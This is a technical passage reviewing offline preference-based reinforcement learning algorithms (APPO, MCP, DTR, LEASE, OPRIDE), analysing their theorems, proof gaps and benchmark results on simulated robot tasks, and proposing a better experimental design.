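To find the response, the learner needs the policy's average return under each candidate reward function. APPO-rollout, a preliminary version, gets it by running the policy, which requires known dynamics or access to the environment.

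APPO removes this requirement with a change of variables. It searches over critics f instead of reward functions, and assigns to each critic the reward function that would make it exactly right for the current policy:

r_h(s, a) = f_h(s, a) − average of f_{h+1} over the next state and the policy's next action

This is the Bellman equation solved for the reward. For the coffee robot that always runs, the correct values with a full cup are 3.12, 2.8 and 2, and the formula recovers a reward of 2 at each step. If a candidate critic lowers the middle value to 2.5, the reward for running becomes 2.5 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.7 at step 2 and 3.12 − 0.4 × 2.5 = 2.12 at step 1. Three runs without an early spill then have a return of 5.82, and an immediate spill has a return of 2.12. The difference is 3.70 instead of 4, so this pair of trajectories contributes 0.30 to the penalty if r̂ is correct.

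The critic also gives the policy's lead without any new trajectories, by the same calculation as in OPAC. The estimated dynamics enter only through the average over next states. The full algorithm is:

1. Fit r̂ and the dynamics by maximum likelihood.
2. For the current policy, find the critic that minimises the lead plus λ times the average absolute difference.
3. Update the policy with exponential weights, as in OPAC, and return to step 2.

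After K rounds, the agent picks one of the K policies at random. OPAC fits the critic and the reward function separately, so it has to penalise violations of the Bellman equation. APPO satisfies the equation by construction but, unlike OPAC, needs a model of the dynamics.

### APPO's theorem

Theorem 4.1 of Kang and Oh assumes that returns are sums of per-step rewards and that one Markov policy produced the log. The reward and dynamics classes must contain the truth. The critic class must contain the action values of every policy under every candidate reward function. The log must also cover the trajectories of the optimal policy, with trajectory coverage C_traj, and λ must be slightly above C_traj. With high probability, the loss is then at most a constant times

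C_traj κ √(H log(|𝓡|/δ) / N_p) + H r_max √(max{HK log(H|𝓕|/δ), log(H|𝓟|/δ)} / N_u) + H r_max √(log |A| / K)

Here N_p is the number of comparisons and N_u the number of unlabelled trajectory pairs. |𝓡|, |𝓟| and |𝓕| count the candidate reward functions, dynamics and critics for one step.

The proof shows why the penalty can replace a confidence set. Let r_k be the response in round k, let d(r) be the average absolute difference between r and r̂, and let ε_fit be the root mean squared error of r̂ on logged pairs. Apart from sampling errors, two inequalities hold:

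true lead of the target ≤ (target's lead under r_k) + λ d(r_k) + √C_traj × ε_fit

true lead of policy k ≥ (policy k's lead under r_k) + λ d(r_k) − λ ε_fit

In the first, replacing the true reward with r̂ changes the target's lead by at most √C_traj × ε_fit, and replacing r̂ with r_k changes it by at most λ d(r_k), because λ exceeds trajectory coverage. The second holds because r_k minimises the penalised lead, so its penalised lead is no larger than that of the true reward, whose penalty is at most λ ε_fit. Subtracting one from the other cancels λ d(r_k). This leaves the ε_fit terms and the difference between the two policies' leads under r_k, which the exponential weights keep small on average over the rounds.

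Kang and Oh say that APPO needs as many comparisons as FREEHAND-transition, but APPO's number grows with the coverage coefficient C_traj², while FREEHAND's grows with C_r², which is at most C_traj. If the target always follows a route that makes up 1% of the log, C_r² is about 50 and C_traj² is 10,000. Replacing the average absolute difference with the root mean squared difference would remove this gap, because the same argument would then need λ to exceed only √C_traj, and the number of comparisons would grow with C_traj.

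The lower bound of Zhan and colleagues does not apply under APPO's assumptions, because it relies on the tied log, which no Markov policy can produce. Kang and Oh cite this bound as evidence that trajectory coverage is essential, but with a root mean squared penalty, step coverage would be enough here too. In the ten-step room where the logged robot chose by coin toss, the coverage factor in the number of comparisons would then be 10, whereas C_traj² is about a million.

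For unlabelled data, the theorem requires order H⁵ r_max⁴ / ε⁴ trajectory pairs, while FREEHAND-transition requires order C_P² H² r_max² / ε². With ten steps, returns up to 5 and a tolerated loss of 0.3, the requirements are about 8 billion and 28,000 × C_P² pairs, ignoring constants and logarithms. As with OPAC, the larger number arises because the proof must cover every policy that K rounds of critics could produce.

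APPO's printed figure for the number of unlabelled trajectories is also too low, because it does not depend on coverage. If the target's trajectories made up a millionth of the log, 10,000 unlabelled trajectories would almost certainly include none of them, so the dynamics along them could not be learned. The proof mistakenly omits the factor λ when bounding the penalty's sampling error. Restoring λ multiplies the second term of the bound by about C_traj, and hence the number of unlabelled trajectories by about C_traj².

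### MCP: worst-case dynamics without a confidence set

APPO is pessimistic about rewards but uses a single fitted model of the dynamics. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, present an algorithm that takes the worst case over both, as FREEHAND-transition does. MCP (model-based conservative planning) looks for the policy π that maximises the smallest value, over all r and P in their classes, of

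E_{π,P}[r(τ)] − E_ref[r(τ)] + λ₁ d(r) + λ₂ d(P)

The first penalty is the same average absolute difference as in APPO, taken over the labelled pairs. The second compares P with the fitted dynamics P̂. For every logged transition, it takes the absolute difference between the probabilities P and P̂ assign to the observed next state, then sums these differences over the steps of both trajectories and averages over pairs.

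In each round, MCP finds the worst reward function and dynamics for the current policy, then updates the policy with exponential weights. An action's weight depends on the expected return after taking it in this worst-case model. MCP therefore needs no critic class, but it has to calculate expected returns in every candidate model.

Suppose 1% of logged deliveries used the shortcut through the door, and the door was open every time. Early coffee is worth 3. Lowering the probability of an open door by 0.1 reduces the value of always using the shortcut by 0.3 and adds 0.002 λ₂ to the penalty. With λ₂ = 100, the penalty rises by only 0.2, so the worst-case probability of an open door is zero. It would still be zero if the log held 50,000 trips and the door was open on all 500 that used the shortcut. In the FREEHAND-transition example with a slack of 2, five open doors in five attempts were enough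 to make the shortcut worthwhile. As in APPO, the weights determine how common an action must be in the log before the learner relies on it.

Theorem 4.1 of Wang and Zhou bounds the loss relative to any covered target policy by a constant times

r_max √(log |A| / K) + κ r_max C₁ √(log(𝒩/δ) / N) + H r_max (C₂ + M) √(log(𝒩_P/δ) / N)

The theorem requires the true reward and dynamics to be in their classes, and λ₁ and λ₂ to be of order C₁ and r_max √(C₂M). C₁ and C₂ measure how much larger average absolute errors can be on the target's trajectories than on the log. With the log as the reference, they are at most trajectory coverage and step coverage. (The first term should include a factor of H, as in APPO, because the policy can lose value at every step.)

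Any distribution can serve as the reference, but C₁ is finite only if the log covers both the reference and the target. If the target is the policy that produced the log, the theorem gives what Wang and Zhou call safe policy improvement, meaning MCP does almost as well as that policy or better. Unlike FREEHAND with known dynamics, MCP can do slightly worse than that policy, because even the true reward function incurs a penalty whenever r̂ is not exactly right.

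The number of comparisons MCP needs grows like 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ for APPO's unlabelled trajectories. MCP calculates the policy's value from the models alone, so the proof does not have to control sampling errors for every possible policy. Wang and Zhou's notation allows returns that depend on the whole trajectory and targets that depend on history, but the result is less general because the policy update uses only the current state. A mixture of such policies can't satisfy an owner who wants a run on the last step only if they called "hurry!" at the start.

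### Coverage of the learner's own policies

M limits the theorem more seriously. It is the worst-case model's average error on the states and actions that the learner's current policy reaches, divided by its average error on the log, at the round and step where this ratio is largest. The first policy chooses actions uniformly at random, so it takes the shortcut half the time. If only 1% of the logged trips took it, M can be 50, and if none did, M can be infinite. As printed, the guarantee therefore requires the log to cover the learner's intermediate policies, although Wang and Zhou say that covering the target and the reference is enough.

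The proof has another gap. Its error bound is for reward functions that fit the comparisons well, but the proof applies it to the worst-case reward function, which MCP does not require to fit them well.

Both problems disappear if the proof keeps the penalties on the worst-case models, as APPO's proof does. When λ₁ is at least C₁ and λ₂ is at least r_max C₂, these penalties offset the errors on the target's trajectories. The bound then no longer depends on M, and covering the target and the reference is enough.

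This repair works only if d(P) measures the full difference between two distributions over next states. The penalty as printed can be much smaller. Suppose 1,000 next states are equally likely, and a candidate doubles the probability of half of them and sets the rest to zero. The sum of the absolute differences is 1, but the difference at any one logged next state is 0.001.

Wang and Zhou also adapt MCP to dynamics with a known structure. In a factored model, the state consists of several variables, and each variable's next value depends on the action and a few "parent" variables. With 20 binary variables, two parents each and two actions, a table of the dynamics has 320 entries, compared with about 2 trillion without the structure. The log then has to cover only the combinations of parent values and actions that the target reaches, not whole states. Another version handles robots whose next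 state is a linear function of known features plus Gaussian noise. The bounds for both versions still contain a form of M.

### What "tractable" means

Neither paper proves that its algorithm finishes in a reasonable time. Kang and Oh call APPO computationally efficient because each round fits a critic and updates a policy, two standard problems that people routinely solve with neural networks and gradient descent. They acknowledge that fitting the critic is generally non-convex. Wang and Zhou call MCP tractable because it replaces a confidence-set constraint with penalties. Its inner problem still requires minimising over reward functions and dynamics together, with the same products of transition probabilities that make FREEHAND-transition hard.

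Both theorems assume exact minimisation in every round. If each round's objective is instead within ε_opt of its minimum, this adds at most ε_opt to the loss, by APPO's argument and by the repaired argument for MCP. But there is generally no way to tell how far a trained network is from the minimum. If tractable only means that one can run gradient descent on the objective, the multiplier version of FREEHAND is tractable too. APPO and MCP add a performance guarantee for a penalty with a fixed weight.

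Wang and Zhou ran the practical versions of both algorithms on one graphics card, where 100,000 training steps took 33.5 minutes for MCP and 36.8 minutes for APPO.

### The algorithms people actually run

Much applied work leaves out worst-case reward functions. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces a method called DTR, describes the usual approach as two phases. The first fits a reward model and uses it to label every step in the log, and the second runs an ordinary offline algorithm on those labels. Neither phase uses a confidence set, although the paper's general form of an offline algorithm follows FREEHAND's steps. According to the paper, overestimated rewards lead the second phase to join pieces of different trajectories too optimistically.

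The version of APPO that Kang and Oh tested keeps the adversarial critic and the absolute differences but drops the model of the dynamics. The code uses the one next state in the log, whereas the analysis averages over possible next states. This is exact if the dynamics are deterministic. For the coffee robot at step 2, however, the correct critic would imply a reward of 0.8 when the cup stays full and 2.8 when it spills, instead of 2 in both cases, so even the correct critic would incur a penalty because the next state is random.

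The weight also differs from the one in the theorem. The code multiplies the lead by 0.03 instead of the penalty by λ, which corresponds to a λ of about 33. Kang and Oh use this value for every task in their main experiments, regardless of coverage. They also compare short segments instead of whole episodes, and train a single policy network by gradient steps instead of mixing K policies.

MCP's code departs further from its analysis. Wang and Zhou simulate the policy for only about two steps at a time from logged states, so the worst-case model never predicts a whole episode. They return the last policy, although the theorem covers one chosen at random from all the policies produced. In such a game, the last policy can be much worse than the average. They also adjust λ₁ and λ₂ for each data set.

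They also add a behaviour-cloning term, absent from the theorem, which penalises the policy for choosing actions that differ from the logged ones. This term discourages unfamiliar actions by itself, so a good score for this version does not show how much the worst-case models contributed.

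## What the benchmark experiments show

Researchers test offline preference-based methods on simulated robots, where they can run the trained policy and measure its true return. In Meta-World, a robot arm presses buttons, opens drawers or sweeps objects towards a goal. D4RL provides logs for robots that run (the MuJoCo tasks), a robotic hand (Adroit) and a four-legged robot in a maze (AntMaze). D4RL scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

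### APPO and MCP

In *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Kang and Oh tested APPO on eight Meta-World tasks. Each log held 100,000 to 800,000 steps from agents that succeeded about half the time. The learner also received 500 or 1,000 labelled pairs of 25-step segments. A program labelled the pairs using the true reward. It marked the segment with the higher return as preferred if the returns differed by more than 12.5, and recorded a tie otherwise.

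The most informative baseline is MR, which uses the same fitted reward as APPO but passes it to implicit Q-learning (IQL), an ordinary offline algorithm that learns only from logged actions. The table gives percentage success rates with 1,000 labels and their standard deviations over five runs.

| Task | APPO | MR | IQL with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | 59.0 ± 19.0 | 8.5 ± 5.8 | 88.3 ± 4.8 |
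| Press button, with wall | 63.0 ± 18.4 | 0.5 ± 0.5 | 56.3 ± 6.3 |
| Turn dial | 81.4 ± 6.7 | 69.4 ± 4.7 | 75.4 ± 5.5 |
| Close box | 34.2 ± 18.5 | 27.0 ± 14.5 | 93.4 ± 3.1 |
| Open drawer | 98.6 ± 2.7 | 98.4 ± 2.8 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Pull lever | 77.0 ± 4.4 | 89.0 ± 3.9 | 98.5 ± 1.8 |
| Sweep into | 18.2 ± 11.1 | 26.0 ± 5.5 | 78.8 ± 8.0 |
| Sweep | 17.4 ± 12.4 | 87.5 ± 7.9 | 98.3 ± 1.9 |
| Mean | 56.1 | 50.8 | 86.1 |

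APPO's higher mean depends on the two button tasks. On the other six, MR averages 66 and APPO 54. MR almost never presses the button behind the wall, even though its reward function is the same as APPO's, so the difference on that task must come from how the two methods learn a policy. Three other baselines ranked lower on average: Preference Transformer (PT), which scores steps in the context of earlier ones, and IPL and DPPO, which do not use a separate reward model.

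With 500 labels instead of 1,000, APPO's mean was only 2 points lower, and its success rate at sweeping was higher, at 27%. Kang and Oh (2026) later reported in *Offline Preference-based Value Optimization* that APPO's training is unstable and can fail even after tuning.

Wang and Zhou tested MCP on eight Meta-World tasks with real human feedback and describe its performance as competitive with the best offline methods. The behaviour-cloning term in their code may account for part of this performance.

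### DTR, LEASE and OPRIDE

DTR imitates logged trajectories that have high fitted returns, and gradually gives more weight to a critic. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* reports tests on nine MuJoCo logs, each with 2,000 crowdsourced labels on pairs of 200-step segments. DTR averaged 82.9 ± 1.2, compared with 73.3 for IQL on fitted rewards and 77.4 for FTB, which generates improved trajectories with a diffusion model. The IQL and FTB scores came from earlier papers, so the runs may differ in ways other than the method. On six Adroit logs with 50-step segments, DTR averaged 49.1 and IQL 38.1.

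*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests how well a policy can be learned from 100 labels. The method simulates new trajectories in a learned model of the dynamics, labels pairs of them with the fitted reward, and keeps the pairs on which several reward models agree with high confidence. People labelled the MuJoCo segments, and a program labelled the Adroit ones. The policy learner was either IQL or conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of actions that the log does not support. Each average below covers six logs and three runs.

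| Policy learner and tasks | 2,000 labels | 100 labels | 100 labels with LEASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, MuJoCo | 64.5 ± 6.5 | 59.4 ± 0.9 | 64.4 ± 4.0 |
| IQL, MuJoCo | 77.9 ± 2.5 | 65.2 ± 2.2 | 66.4 ± 1.1 |
| CQL, Adroit | 63.0 ± 5.5 | 59.4 ± 1.3 | 61.5 ± 2.9 |
| IQL, Adroit | 70.1 ± 4.2 | 67.1 ± 4.8 | 71.3 ± 1.9 |

Most of LEASE's 5-point gain in the first row comes from a single log, where the score rose from 77.7 to 98.6 with a standard deviation of 18.1. In the second row, nearly all of the loss from using fewer labels comes from two logs that contain expert data, and LEASE recovers almost none of that loss.

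OPRIDE chooses which logged segments to ask about. On ten Meta-World tasks, with ten questions per task about pairs of 50-step segments, *OPRIDE* reports an average score of 65.3 ± 3.3 for its method. IDRL, which picks the questions that are most informative about the best policy, scored 57.0 ± 6.3. PT scored 31.4 ± 2.9, and OPRL, which picks questions on which its reward models disagree, scored 30.4 ± 4.2. On six AntMaze tasks, the averages were 56.8 ± 4.8 for OPRIDE, 52.8 ± 3.6 for IDRL, 50.4 ± 2.5 for PT and 27.1 ± 1.7 for OPRL. All four methods used IQL to learn the policy.

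### Good scores from wrong rewards

A method can score well on a benchmark without learning what people prefer. If a learner is trained with a reward of zero everywhere and a penalty for unfamiliar actions, it will imitate the logged behavior. For example, if the log shows a robot that usually delivered coffee successfully, the learned policy will usually deliver it too.

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) found that a trivial reward function already produces a good policy on many standard offline tasks, which makes those tasks unsuitable for testing learned rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) examined the cause in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Some of their learners did well even with the true rewards negated. They attribute this to the combination of pessimism, which keeps the learner where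 the log has data, and logs that mostly contain reasonable behaviour.

Episode length can add to the effect. In MuJoCo's Hopper task, an episode ends when the one-legged robot falls, so a constant positive reward per step favours staying upright, which is a large part of the task.

Labels seem to make almost no difference on the medium-quality log for HalfCheetah, another MuJoCo robot. Liu and colleagues report that, with CQL, LEASE scored 43.4 with 20 labels and 43.5 with 100, while ordinary reward learning scored 43.4 with 2,000. In the DTR experiments, an imitation method with no critic scored 42.5.

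*OPRIDE* includes a direct check that trains IQL on zero, random or negated rewards. Four of the tasks also appear in the paper's main comparison, so their scores can be compared between the two experiments.

| Reward used | Push | Push, with wall | Soccer | Sweep | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 57.5 | 81.9 | 33.3 | 29.0 | 50.4 |
| Random | 34.4 | 80.1 | 41.1 | 29.0 | 46.2 |
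| True reward negated | 4.6 | 17.6 | 44.0 | 24.9 | 22.8 |
| OPRL, ten labels | 10.6 | 7.4 | 34.3 | 6.8 | 14.8 |
| PT, ten labels | 16.7 | 74.8 | 51.3 | 8.0 | 37.7 |
| IDRL, ten labels | 30.7 | 89.2 | 44.3 | 73.0 | 59.3 |
| OPRIDE, ten labels | 59.1 | 102.2 | 45.4 | 78.5 | 71.3 |

Setting the reward to zero gives a higher average score than either OPRL or PT, so on these tasks a reward function fitted to ten labels can be worse than none. On the soccer task, negating the true reward works about as well as OPRIDE (44.0 ± 6.4 against 45.4 ± 3.9). The sweeping task is the only one where OPRIDE's score is clearly due to the labels. The logs were designed to be difficult, with 5% of their data coming from noisy versions of a hand-written expert policy, compared with 100% in the logs that Li and colleagues used.

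Some later benchmarks avoid the problem. Kang and Oh chose logs that Choi and colleagues collected in 2024 because random or constant rewards do not produce good policies on them, so a high score on these logs is evidence that the labels contributed. DTR and LEASE rely on the MuJoCo and Adroit logs, which date from 2020, before anyone had described the problem.

### Ablations of pessimism

The OPRIDE experiments include the closest thing to a test of pessimistic rewards, a baseline called PDS that lowers fitted rewards where they are uncertain. Adding PDS to PT changed the average score from 31.4 to 25.0 on Meta-World and from 50.4 to 51.7 on AntMaze. One task, where the score fell from 74.8 to 3.4, accounts for the whole Meta-World decline. Without that task, the Meta-World average is 26.6 for PT alone and 27.5 with PDS, so there is no sign of a general benefit on either benchmark.

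OPRIDE uses a different form of pessimism, which gives less weight to future rewards wherever several value estimates disagree. This discounting acts on action values inside the policy learner and does not involve a worst-case reward function. In an ablation on seven tasks with randomly chosen questions, it raised PT's average from 46 to 58. Choosing the questions by OPRIDE's rule as well raised the average to 83.

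DTR's pessimism comes from imitating logged trajectories. Imitation alone averaged 67.5 on the MuJoCo tasks, compared with 82.9 for the full method. Keeping the critic's weight constant instead of increasing it during training lowered the score by about 3 points. Neither comparison varied how the method handles uncertainty about the reward.

Kang and Oh varied APPO's penalty weight λ and found that a wide range of values works, though tuning improves both success and stability. Results from their later method, PVO, cast more doubt on whether the worst-case reward helps. PVO keeps APPO's idea of matching differences in return between pairs of trajectories, but drops the adversarial term and learns a policy much as IQL does. Kang and Oh report that PVO consistently outperforms earlier methods, and that replacing the usual step-by-step loss with the trajectory-pair loss improves other algorithms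 too. APPO's success on the button tasks may therefore come from its trajectory-pair loss rather than its pessimism.

### Why the scores barely test the theorems

The theorems concern comparisons of complete episodes, which can last 1,000 steps in MuJoCo, but the people and programs in these experiments compared segments of 25 to 200 steps. This mismatch caused a problem in DTR's experiments, where a transformer reward model trained on 200-step segments could not handle longer inputs, so the researchers had to apply it to one 200-step piece at a time. In a 712-step Hopper episode, its rewards then rose and fell every 200 steps, regardless of what the robot was doing. A simpler network that took one step at a time as input led to better policies. This compares two reward classes, but the transformer's problem was input length, so the result provides little evidence about the drawbacks of a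 larger class.

The programmed labels in APPO's tests do not meet the theorem's conditions, even though they contain no mistakes and depend only on the difference in return, as the theory assumes. As that difference grows, the probability of a preference jumps from 0 to 1/2 and then to 1, so the link function is flat almost everywhere and the link constant κ is infinite. Even if the labels followed a sigmoid, the bounds would be too large for any experiment with 2,000 labels to contradict. APPO's reward network gives each step a value between −1 and 1, so the returns of two 25-step segments can differ by up to 50, which makes κ about 5 × 10²¹. For DTR's 200-step segments, κ would be about 10¹⁷⁴.

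The logs differ in how well they cover the target policy, but these comparisons do not measure coverage. Adding expert data to the medium-quality HalfCheetah log raised DTR's score from 43.6 to 91.9, which is consistent with the theory. However, it also raised the pure imitation method's score from 42.5 to 68.7, and it would help any learner that copies its data.

The number of labels had too small an effect to estimate how quickly performance improves as labels are added. Going from 20 to 100 labels raised LEASE's MuJoCo average with CQL from 63.6 to 64.4, with a standard deviation of 4.0 in both cases. If the loss due to reward errors shrank like 1/√N, where N is the number of labels, this gain would imply that those errors lowered the average by about 1.4 points with 20 labels. The data are equally compatible with no effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that the rewards in these tasks are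 simple enough to learn from very few comparisons.

### Separating a pessimistic reward from a cautious policy learner

A suitable experiment would test a plain and a pessimistic reward, each with and without the policy learner's own penalty for unfamiliar actions. All four combinations would need the same log, labels, networks and tuning effort. Training on zero, random and negated rewards would show how well a policy can do from the log alone, and training on the true reward would show how much a better learned reward could help.

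The log should also make the two kinds of caution disagree, for example by recording every behaviour equally often but labelling some much less than others. Suppose a log contains equal numbers of trips along 22 routes. People have compared A with B 100 times, and each of the other 20 routes with A only twice. If each of those 20 is truly 1 point worse than A, there is a 78% chance that at least one wins both of its comparisons, and a flexible fitted reward will then rank that route above A. Cautious policy learning provides no reason to avoid the route, because the log contains as many trips along it as along A, but FREEHAND's confidence set does, because two comparisons are weak evidence.

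This design would also distinguish between the practical algorithms. APPO computes its penalty on unlabelled pairs, in which all the routes are equally common, so with the weight its theorem prescribes it would follow the fitted reward and take the wrong route. (The theorem would not apply here, since it assumes the labelled pairs are a random sample of the log's trajectories.) MCP computes its reward penalty on labelled pairs, so it could avoid the mistake with a suitable weight. Some versions of the test should make a rarely compared route the best one, to measure how much pessimism lowers the return.

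Five runs per method would be too few, because with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is typical of APPO, they have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 20 points. The same chance of detecting a 5-point difference requires about 64 runs per method. Each run should use freshly drawn labels as well as new initial network weights, because the guarantees concern unlucky draws of the data. The experimenters could then add comparisons of the neglected routes while leaving the logged trips unchanged. If the pessimistic reward caused the better scores, its advantage over the plain reward should shrink as these comparisons are added, even with the cautious policy learner.
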